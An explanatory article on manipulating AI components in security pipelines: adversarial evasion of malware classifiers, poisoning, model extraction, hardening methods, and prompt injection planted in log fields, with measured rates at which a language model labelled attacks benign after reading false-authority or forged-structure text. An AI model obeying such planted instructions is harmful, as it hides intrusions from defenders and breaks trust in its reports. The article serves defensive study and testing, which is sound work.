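# Securing AI models against manipulation: model protection, adversarial testing and runtime controls in automated security pipelines

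## AI components in a security pipeline and how their inputs can be manipulated

A security pipeline is a chain of automated steps that collects files, messages or logs, judges them and responds. Organisations build these pipelines because they have more data than their staff can review. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions, receives thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Triage means deciding which alerts are real and urgent and which can be closed, and trained models now do some of it. An AI component is any step of the pipeline whose output comes from such a model. The model may be a classifier, which assigns a label, a language model, which writes text, or an agent, which is a language model that can call tools, for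 example to run a command or block an address.

All of these components have to process data that attackers write. A malware scanner, for example, exists to examine files from unknown sources. The attacker who wants a wrong verdict is therefore often the one who writes the input, and can design it to produce that verdict. A manipulated input is data that an attacker has shaped to change what an AI component outputs or does.

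### An example pipeline

In this composite example, which does not describe a specific product, a company receives an email with an attachment. One model identifies the attachment's file type, and that label determines which specialised scanner receives the file. The scanner, also a classifier, labels the file as malicious or harmless. If it flags the file, ordinary software raises an alert. A language model summarises the alert and ranks it against others in the queue, and an agent then either isolates the recipient's machine from the network or closes the case.

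| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-type model | The attachment's bytes | A label such as "PDF" | Every byte of the file, plus its name and extension |
| Specialised scanner | The same bytes | A score and a verdict | Every byte, and indirectly the choice of scanner |
| Alert | The verdict, file details, email headers | A structured record | File name, subject line, sender's display name, any text copied out of the file |
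| Language model | The developer's standing instructions, the alert record, related log lines | A summary and a rank | The copied fields, which now sit inside the model's prompt |
| Agent | The summary, the rank, results of its own searches | A tool call that isolates the machine or closes the case | Whatever attacker text survives in the summary or turns up in the searches |

The last column shows that the attacker controls less of the input at each later step, while a wrong output does more damage. At the first step, the attacker can alter anything in the file, provided it still works on the victim's machine, and the output is only a label. But a wrong label sends the file to a scanner for some other format, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports this misrouting in Gmail. By the last step, the attacker may control only a file name and a line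 of text, but the output can disconnect a machine from the network.

Attacker text starts to mix with trustworthy text in the alert record, before any model is involved. The record puts the attacker's file name beside the scanner's score and the name of the recipient's machine, which the attacker did not write. Unless the developer labels the fields carefully, nothing in the record shows who wrote each one. Logs have the same weakness because a server records the web addresses and attempted usernames that visitors send it, as *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out.

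### How far security teams use language models

The first two steps of the example use old technology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces demonstrated attacks on learned spam filters back to 2004. The language model and the agent are newer, and there is little evidence on how many teams run them.

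Nath and colleagues give the most detailed picture. They analysed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit security forums, all but 29 of them from a single forum. Of the 373 posts that revealed a stage of adoption, 200 described active use of language-model tools, 123 described curiosity or evaluation, and 50 described neither. Triage and incident response came up in 43% of the posts that mentioned a use, but in only 18% of the posts about uses already adopted, behind writing scripts and queries (28%) and writing reports (26%).

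Most posters used the model to test ideas during an investigation, and some ran pipelines in which it proposes a verdict for a person to approve. Only five posts described fully autonomous workflows. In one, a self-described chief information security officer described a system that isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts by itself, so the last step of the example pipeline exists in practice, though it was rare among the posts. Another poster's team lets a language model handle noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the outliers to a person. Closing an alert is also an action, and probably the one an intruder would most like to trigger, even though it seems much less drastic than isolating a machine.

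These are counts of posts, not organisations. Nobody verified the posters' jobs, and Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than their colleagues are. But the data are a year old and use was rising: 7 of 26 posts described active use in the eleven months to September 2024, and 181 of 312 did in the next eleven months. In a survey by the security company Mimecast, reported by the trade publication IT Brew in 2026, 55% of organisations said they use AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier. That figure is a vendor's, reported second-hand, and it covers AI of any kind, so it doesn't distinguish language models from older classifiers.

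### How the models reach an output

A classifier turns an input into numbers and the numbers into a score. For a file scanner, the numbers may be the raw bytes, or features such as the file's size and the system functions it calls. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many files labelled malicious or harmless and adjusts the model's parameters until its scores are close to the labels. The trained scanner computes a score $f(x)$ for a file $x$ and flags the file if $f(x) \geq t$, where $t$ is a threshold that the vendor or the customer has chosen. The score depends on whatever features happened to separate malicious from harmless files in the training set, not on a direct test for harm. Some of those features are incidental, so an attacker can change them without changing what the file does. The attacker's goal is to find an altered file $x'$ that still does what $x$ does but scores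 $f(x') < t$.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In the example pipeline, the sequence begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the alert record. The instructions work because training has made compliant continuations likely after such text. A sentence in a file name can have the same effect if it looks like an instruction.

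Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this single channel, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because database engines handle commands and values differently. With parameterised queries, the engine treats whatever a visitor types as a value and never as a command. Current language models have no such distinction to enforce. Developers can wrap untrusted text in tags, or train the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely and don't rule it out.

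David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. He and NIST disagree less than it seems, because Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that designers assume injection can succeed wherever a model reads untrusted material. But David C seems right about the practical danger that someone who takes the SQL analogy literally will look for a patch.

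### Classes of attack

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage when they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Four of its classes matter most for a security pipeline.

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the example, the attacker modifies the malicious attachment until the scanner's score drops below the threshold. This is harder with files than with photographs, where much of the research began. A photograph is still usable after a small change to any pixel, but a program may not run if the wrong byte is changed. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods from image research often produce infeasible examples when applied to security data.

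Prompt injection is text, placed in the data a language model reads, that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted context. NIST distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the model's user, from indirect injection, where a third party plants the text in material the model will later read. Security pipelines mostly face indirect injection, which usually harms the model's legitimate user.

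Evasion and injection can be hard to tell apart. In 2026 the email security company Sublime Security described phishing messages padded with large amounts of harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel, in a font too small for people to see. The padding makes the message as a whole look innocent but contains no instructions. This is evasion if the filter is a classifier, and arguably injection if the filter is a language model that treats the padding as trusted context. Sublime's Luke Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, and that he had not seen the trick work.

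Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because anyone can submit files to the threat-intelligence platforms that supply data for malware classification. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then provide the labels. Vassilev and colleagues recount an incident on one of these platforms, VirusTotal, in which someone caused a ransomware family to be misclassified by submitting many similar but not identical samples of it. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker has to influence the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

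Model extraction is the copying of a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. It does not harm the pipeline directly, but it helps an attacker prepare later attacks. With a good enough copy of the scanner, an attacker can try thousands of altered files in private and send the company only one that passes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on a commercial product, in which researchers trained a stand-in for Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real one.

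### What the attacker wants

NIST groups attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy, and adds misuse for generative models. It is more useful for a pipeline owner to ask what goes wrong at its end.

The obvious aim is to make the pipeline miss an attack. The scanner passes a malicious file, or the language model ranks a real alert at the bottom of the queue, and nobody looks at it. In June 2025, according to IT Brew, the security firm Check Point found malware containing instructions for AI-based security tools to report that they had found no malware.

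False alarms can serve an attacker just as well. They can block legitimate business, and enough of them will wear out the analysts or push the company to raise the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early poisoning attack in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter then flagged more legitimate email as spam.

A less familiar aim is refusal, where the attacker wants the AI component to give no usable answer. The NIST taxonomy lists several ways to cause this by injection, including text that tells a model it may not use its search tool or that makes it return an empty output. The harm depends on the software around the model. If the pipeline records a missing answer as "nothing found", it misses the attack. A pipeline that fails closed blocks or escalates when it gets an error, refusal or missing answer. This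 is safer, but it lets an attacker who can cause refusals at will overwhelm the human team with escalations.

The last aim, a harmful action, requires an agent with tools. Forged evidence could lead the agent in the example to isolate a healthy server or block a customer's address. David C writes that, in the worst case, the owner should expect anything an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

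### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters. Few outsiders have this knowledge, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up against a worst-case attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. This can be enough to evade a classifier, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do so. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. In an adaptive attack, the attacker redesigns the attack to defeat the particular defence it faces.

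Real attackers often don't use sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that had been manipulated, mostly with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the choice of denominator can change the figure greatly. Pandey and Bhujang counted per log entry. In one of their tests, published in May 2026, false claims of authority led the language model gpt-4o-mini to label 82 of 120 malicious entries as benign, a rate of 68%. OpenAI has long since replaced that model with newer ones, so the figure illustrates the counting better than it does current risk. If an attack works in 5% of attempts and the attacker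 can make twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The same weakness therefore has a correct attack success rate of 5% when counted per attempt and 64% when counted per series of twenty attempts.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones, because nearly all inputs are harmless. Suppose a company receives 100,000 attachments a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its scanner catches 95 of those with a false-positive rate of 1%. The scanner will also flag 999 harmless files, so fewer than one alert in ten will be real. The false-positive rate and the attack success rate are only meaningful together, since a detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless entries in each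 of their tests so that a detector could not score well by flagging everything.

Defenders have three kinds of protection. Model protection makes the model itself harder to fool and guards its weights, files and training data against theft and tampering. Adversarial testing means attacking one's own pipeline and measuring how often the attacks succeed. Runtime controls filter what the model reads and writes while the pipeline is running, and limit what the model can do once an attacker has manipulated it.

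## Altered files that mislead malware classifiers, and how classifiers are hardened

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The attacker wants to turn a malicious file $x$ into a working file $x'$ whose score $f(x')$ falls below the scanner's threshold $t$. Let $B(x)$ stand for all the files that behave as $x$ does when a victim opens them, and let $d(x, x')$ measure how much the attacker has changed, for example as a count of altered bytes. Evasion is then the problem

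$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < t.$$

In words, find the smallest change that alters the verdict while the file keeps working.

This formulation comes from research on images, where the size of the change matters because a person should still see the same thing in the picture. Programs don't have to pass this visual check, so an attacker who has to change 1,000 bytes instead of 10 loses almost nothing if the program still runs. For malware, the important constraint is therefore that $x'$ stays inside $B(x)$, and $d$ is mainly useful for measuring how fragile a model is.

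An attacker who knows an image classifier's parameters can easily alter a photograph to mislead the model. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would move if each pixel changed slightly, and then nudges every pixel in the direction that helps. Altering a program's bytes in the same way would break the program.

Attackers face a further obstacle with the many scanners that judge a file by a list of features instead of its raw bytes. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) studies Android malware detectors that use between 379 and 11,912 features, mostly answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether the app asks for a certain permission. In theory, an attacker can flip whichever answers lower the score most, but someone must then write an app with exactly those features, which may be impossible. Adding a feature means adding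 real code, which may bring other features with it, and removing one may mean deleting the code that steals the victim's data. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem. Software can compute features from a program, but nothing can reliably produce a program from a list of features.

Attacks on real programs avoid the problem by changing the program first and then recomputing its features. The attacker collects changes that leave a program working and tries combinations of them, so every candidate is a working program and the search stays within $B(x)$. McFadden and colleagues repeat four requirements for such changes from earlier research: a real attacker must be able to make them, the malicious behaviour must survive, the file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must remain after any clean-up before the scan.

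### Gmail's file-type model

The clearest example on a live system comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025), in which Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's malware checks with the Gmail team's permission. Running the most thorough scanners on every attachment would take too much computing power, so Gmail checks for signatures of known malware, identifies the file's type, and passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type, alongside older rule-based tools.

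Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, regardless of its size: the first 512, the last 512 and 512 from the middle. It outputs a probability for each file type it can identify, and there were 113 of these when the researchers tested it. If it misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that doesn't check for threats specific to PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

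The altered PDF has to open normally, so the researchers first looked for blind spots, which are bytes that a file format ignores or uses only for descriptive text such as comments and names. Most common formats have plenty of them, and an attacker can usually free up more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes to alter.

The search then runs in rounds. The attacker computes the gradient of Magika's error with respect to each byte and picks the few blind-spot positions where a change would matter most. They try many replacement values at those positions, run Magika on each resulting file, and keep the single replacement that does most to produce a wrong label. The next round starts from the new file. The search is greedy because the attacker takes the best immediate step in each round without planning ahead. Nasr and colleagues adapted it from a 2023 attack that finds text to append to a language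 model's prompt.

Computing the gradient requires Magika's parameters, which Google had published. The researchers confirmed that Gmail used the same parameters at the time by sending test files through it. Anyone could therefore have run a white-box attack in private and sent Gmail only the finished file.

When the researchers did not require altered files to keep working, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 test files covering all 113 types. They then restricted the search to blind spots in seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. Changing thirteen bytes fooled Magika on 90% of these files, and changing more bytes fooled it on all of them.

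These rates count files that Magika mislabelled, not malware that reached an inbox. The only evidence for Gmail as a whole comes from one malicious PDF, which popular antivirus products already missed. The researchers altered it to fool both Magika and the older file-type tools. They also removed the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's label. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the extension. This one result, obtained under favourable conditions, shows that the attack was possible, but not how often real attackers could have used it.

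### The defence that Google deployed

Nasr and colleagues wanted Gmail's private model to differ so much from the public one that attacks built on the public copy would fail. Retraining the model from a different random starting point helped at first. Attacks that fooled one copy by changing 10 bytes fooled another only 35% of the time. But an attacker can train several copies and look for changes that fool all of them, and with enough copies the success rate rose back towards the white-box level. Secretly shifting which parts of the file the model reads worked better, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitute models with different guesses about the shift eventually succeeded more than 90% of the time.

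The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It splits the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and uses a secret key to apply one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more rounds. The private model learns from the scrambled files. Changing one byte now alters other bytes in its block in a way that depends on the key, so an attacker can no longer use the public model to work out which changes will matter. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for the model to learn from, but accuracy fell markedly when the researchers added more. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

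In a test of the defense, the attacker had 512 substitute models, each with its own key. With 50 changed bytes, the attack fooled the defended model in 20% of attempts.

The fall in attack success from 90% with 13 changed bytes to 20% with 50 is partly due to the attacker's loss of white-box access. The earlier tests suggest that this loss alone wouldn't stop an attacker with many substitute models, so the scrambling also explains much of the fall. An attacker could also change more than 50 bytes, because 1,000 blind-spot bytes are available. Nasr and colleagues report that enough changes, even random ones, can still fool the defended model, and that an attacker who can query it directly does better than one who relies on substitutes. They aimed only to stop the file-type model from being the weakest part of the pipeline, and at publication they reported that none of their attacks still worked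 on the deployed system.

### Attacks with less knowledge of the target

McFadden and colleagues (August 2026) assumed a much less privileged attacker, who learns only whether the detector called a file malicious and gets at most 20 such verdicts per file. Their system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program practises against a stand-in detector that the attacker has trained on other data. At each step, it either adds a code fragment from a harmless app or submits the file for a verdict. It earns a large reward for evading detection and loses a point for each added fragment and each failed submission, so it learns which fragments to add and when to submit the file.

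The researchers combined seven detector designs, three feature sets and two training years to make 42 detectors, then tested all 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target. On average, the attack got 78.8% of malware files past the target, using 7.4 queries per file. When the stand-in and the target differed only in their training files, it succeeded on 96.6% of files with 3.6 queries. Given the same code fragments, the strongest earlier attack designed for Android succeeded on 65.2% of files across all pairings, and the strongest of five reinforcement-learning attacks that the researchers adapted from Windows succeeded on about 73%.

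A control that randomly chose which fragments to use and when to submit still reached 59.4%. The attack's strength therefore seems to come more from the supply of harmless code than from how skillfully the program selects it. This is a problem for defenders because harmless apps are easy to obtain.

The detectors, which include a linear classifier, a random forest and several neural networks, are research designs, not commercial products. The 78.8% figure applies only to malware that every classifier caught before it was altered. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each fragment would change the features instead of building and running every altered app.

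A defender could respond by running the suspicious program in a sandbox (an isolated machine) and judging what it does. Some classifiers read the resulting sequence of API calls (requests the program makes to the operating system). *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone et al., 2024) showed that attackers can alter this sequence too. Its tool patches a Windows program so that it makes extra, harmless calls between the ones it needs. The tool never removes a call, because that could break the malware. It uses gradients from a model the attacker knows to choose which call to add and where.

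Malware doesn't behave identically on every run. Network conditions, timing and other running programs change the sequence of calls it makes, so an extra call that would disguise one run may land in the wrong place in the next. The researchers recorded each sample five times. One version of their method optimised the added calls against the longest recording, and another looked for additions that worked on all five.

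The researchers' headline success rate of 99% is a best case, from 72 of 73 runs under tight limits on the number and variety of calls the tool could add. Under the loosest limits, the altered malware evaded the same detector, a recurrent neural network from 2022, in 57% or 65% of runs, depending on the version. Against a different network from 2020, a black-box attack succeeded in between 47% and 63% of runs. That last result is weak evidence because the 2020 network could not reliably recognise even the original malware at its recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers had to raise that rate to between 10% and 32.5% to get detections that the attack could try to evade.

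The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases, which Digregorio and colleagues consider a lower bound because ordinary variation between runs can look like damage. The tests used Windows 7 and two detectors that are now old, so they are a poor guide to success rates against current products. They do show that running files in a sandbox does not by itself stop an attacker from controlling the detector's input.

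### Training on altered files

Adversarial training is the most established way to harden a classifier. The developer attacks the model during training and feeds it the altered files with their correct labels. As a formula, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \left[ \max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \right].$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's score moves away from the correct label $y$. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the developer has allowed for, and the inner maximum is the loss on the version the model handles worst. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these worst-case losses over the training data $D$. The outer minimum means that training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that average as small as possible.

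Suppose a scanner flags any file that scores 0.5 or more. The training data contain one malicious file and one harmless file, and the developer knows two ways to alter the malicious one. The loss is $-\ln(\text{score})$ for malware and $-\ln(1 - \text{score})$ for a harmless file. The table shows the effect of a proposed parameter change.

| File | Score before | Loss before | Score after | Loss after |
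|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Malware with padding | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Malware with borrowed code | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Harmless file | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Ordinary training considers only the unaltered malware and the harmless file. The change would raise their average loss from 0.11 to 0.29, so ordinary training would not make it. Adversarial training replaces the malware with the version that has the highest loss, which is the one with borrowed code. The change then lowers the average loss from 0.86 to 0.36, so adversarial training makes it. The scanner now catches the malware in all three forms, but the harmless file's score is closer to the threshold. The calculation also doesn't account for any alteration the attacker can make that is missing from $\Delta(x)$.

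Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files was 99% without adversarial training, 97% with the 10-byte budget and below 90% with the 15-byte budget. Attacks still succeeded almost every time when the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, and the team dropped the method.

McFadden and colleagues had better results on Android. They trained each detector over 15 rounds, attacking it again in each round with a white-box version of their own system. Their attack then succeeded on an average of 9.9% of malware files, and the strongest earlier Android attack, which was not used in training, succeeded on 16.3%. When they trained with the earlier attack instead, their own system succeeded on 62.4% and the earlier one on 35.6%. They attribute the higher rates to the earlier method repeatedly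 choosing the same few code fragments, which exposes the detector to too little variety.

The hardened detectors did somewhat worse on unaltered apps at first. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 74.8% in the first month, compared with 80.4% for the original detectors. Over three years, both scored poorly, but the hardened detectors did slightly better, with 29.5% compared with 26.7%.

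In a further test, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the code fragments. An attacker with the same half succeeded on 8.7% of files, but one with the full set succeeded on 91.3%. Real attackers can use fragments outside the defender's set, so I give this result more weight than the 9.9%.

Malware also changes without any attack on the model, and a detector loses accuracy as new families appear, a process called drift. Updating a hardened detector to keep up with drift can weaken its hardening. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and the success rate of a white-box attack rose from almost zero to 19.4%. When they added freshly altered malware to each update, the rate stayed at 0.6% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the attack stayed the same throughout the test, and an adaptive attack would probably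 succeed more often.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026), Li, Akil and Bertino asked whether training a detector against one kind of attack protects it against another. They hardened AdvDA, a detector for Windows programs that adapts each month using 500 labelled files. AdvDA converts each program into an image and classifies the image. PGD, a white-box attack, follows the gradient to change the image's pixels slightly, and the result may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise, a black-box attack, changes the program itself by rerouting some of its internal calls through added code that does nothing. It uses the detector's score to choose which calls to reroute.

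The table gives averages over five months of 2024. The attack success rates are based only on the malware files that all nine versions of the study's detector caught before any attack.

| Training | PGD success (stronger setting) | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Against PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
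| Against MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Against MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training against PGD reduced MalGuise's success rate only from 12.9% to 10.2%. That drop is smaller than the variation between months, and some other versions trained against PGD did worse than the unhardened detector. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. The failure against MalGuise matters more to a defender, because MalGuise produces working malware and PGD only produces altered images. Developers who harden a malware detector with PGD, the standard attack from image research, may lose accuracy to defend against something no attacker can send them.

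MalGuise's low starting success rate is partly due to AdvDA's design. Against MalConv, an older network that reads raw bytes, the same attack succeeded on more than 90% of files. Li and colleagues think AdvDA's image network largely ignores small local changes. They suggest running two detectors, one hardened against each attack, and flagging a file if either detects malware. They have not tested this, and it would combine the false positives of both detectors.

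### Certificates and monotone detectors

A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the model's verdict on an input. With one, defenders would no longer depend on a list of known attacks, provided the stated kind covers what attackers do. Certificates for images usually cover every change up to some small size. This works for photographs because a large change would be visible, but a malware author can add megabytes of padding without affecting how the program runs. Researchers have adapted one such method to files, randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), the resulting certificates cover edits to the raw bytes only up to a bounded size.

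Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, limit the kind of change instead of its size. They start from the fact that attackers can easily add content to a compiled program, using public tools that do it automatically, but have difficulty removing content without breaking the program. Removal is especially hard for a criminal who has rented the malware and doesn't have its source code.

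Suppose, then, that the attacker can only add. Write $P \preceq P'$ if additions can turn program $P$ into program $P'$. The detector needs two properties. Its features $\phi$ must never decrease when someone adds content, so that $P \preceq P'$ implies $\phi(P) \leq \phi(P')$ for every feature. And its score must be monotone, meaning that it never falls when a feature rises. If the detector flags $P$, it follows that

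$$f(\phi(P')) \geq f(\phi(P)) \geq t,$$

so it flags $P'$ as well. The proof holds for any amount of added content.

A toy scanner counts $a$, the imported functions that can overwrite files, and $b$, the program's sections. It flags any program whose score, $3a + b$, is at least 10. Ransomware with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$ scores 13, and adding 20 empty sections raises its score to 33. Suppose an ordinary scanner also subtracts a point for each of $c$ text strings typical of legitimate software. If the original ransomware has no such strings, adding ten lowers its score from 13 to 3, below the threshold.

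Removing the subtraction causes false alarms, though. A legitimate backup program with $a = 4$, $b = 5$ and $c = 12$ scores 5 on the ordinary scanner, which passes it, but 17 on the monotone scanner, which flags it. A monotone detector can't lower a file's score for anything an attacker could have added, and that includes much of what distinguishes harmless software.

The proof does not cover removals. If the ransomware's author has the source code and can do without two of the imports, $a$ drops to 1 and the score to 7. Windows often offers several functions that do the same job, so the author can also lower the count of one function by swapping it for another. Features that record proportions are also unsafe, because additions can lower them. If a certain byte makes up 300 of the 1,000 bytes in a file's readable text, adding 2,000 other bytes reduces its share from 30% to 10%. The certificate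 protects only verdicts of "malicious", so it does not help with malware that the detector misses in its original form.

Gimenez and colleagues measured the trade-off on Windows programs. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they chose by hand because attackers would find their values hard to lower. The table gives accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The other columns give the share of 200 initially detected malware files that remained detected under eight automated black-box attacks.

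| Detector | Accuracy, 40 features | Withstood attack | Accuracy, EMBER | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

With the 40 features, the monotone restriction lowered accuracy by 16 points for boosted trees and 21 for neural networks. With EMBER, accuracy fell less, but the restriction gave no protection, because EMBER includes proportions and other features that additions to a file can lower, so the proof doesn't hold. *More Is Never Less* cites a smaller loss for earlier monotone trees that used yes-or-no features of Windows programs, where the detection rate dropped by about 13%.

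The ordinary detectors with the 40 features did nearly as well under attack as the certified ones, and the random forest was far more accurate. Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise. However, its robustness is not proven, and each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so an attacker who spends more time might still evade it.

ERDALT tries to learn the safe features from examples. It analyzes 1,033 altered files to find combinations of features whose value the alterations never lower. For example, if attackers swap one file-opening function for another, the count of each function changes but their sum stays the same. On EMBER, ERDALT reached 93.0% accuracy, and 96.0% of the malware it detected was still detected after the attacks. A simpler method, which discards every feature that was lowered in any of the altered files, did better when combined with a random forest, at 95.2%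 and 100%. Neither result is a full certificate, because the features are only known to be safe against the attacks in the examples, which all came from one public toolkit.

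## Instructions planted in logs, code and malware

To evade a classifier, an attacker usually needs a copy of it, a supply of harmless code or a series of test queries. An attack on a language model further down the pipeline may need none of these. Because the language model reads text, the attacker can plant a sentence in favour of a "harmless" verdict where the model will read it.

### From a web request to the model's prompt

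Suppose an attacker probes a company's public website for SQL injection. The attacker puts a database command in the page address of a request. The request also includes a user-agent string, which normally gives the browser's name and version. Web servers accept almost anything in that string, so the attacker adds a sentence vouching for the traffic, written as if by an administrator.

The web server answers the request and writes a line to its log. Other software copies the line to the company's SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores logs from many machines in one place. Later, an analyst asks a language-model assistant to review recent events. The assistant's software fetches the line and pastes it into the prompt, below the developer's instructions. In the simplest design, the model reads something like this:

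```
time=09:14:02  source=203.0.113.7  uri=/products?id=[database command]
user_agent=[browser name] [sentence vouching for the traffic]  status=500
```

The server supplied the time, the source address and the status code in the record. The attacker wrote the other two values, but the model receives the whole record as one sequence of tokens.

Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who has no credentials or access to the internal network and can't change a log entry once the company has stored it. This attacker knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere, but not how the developer worded its prompt. To inject text through a document or web page, an attacker has to place it where the victim's model will later fetch it. To inject text through logs, an attacker only has to send a request, without knowing where the company keeps its logs, because the server records every request. The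 request that carries the intrusion also contains the text meant to excuse it. Attackers can plant text through DNS queries in the same way, and the research projects LogInject and AIOpsDoom also study text planted in operational data.

### Testing planted text on a log analyst

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well this works. For each test they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection, command injection and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. They planted text in each of the 120, in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could have written, and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then processed each entry.

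They tried four kinds of text:

- A direct override orders the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A false claim of authority imitates a note from the security team.
- Forged structure imitates the markers that software places around data, so that the log appears to end and a final verdict appears to follow.
- A disguised override is a direct override with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data, although the words remain readable.

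The model had to either label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers counted it as a success for the attacker if the model labelled the entry "benign", recommended no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as a success if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a benign judgement that the log contradicted.

They tested every combination under four setups. The first had no defence and joined the fields together, as in the example above. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. The fourth used the tags without the filter and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

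The table gives attack success rates as shares of the 120 malicious entries. It omits the disguised override, which failed in all twelve of its tests.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
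| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

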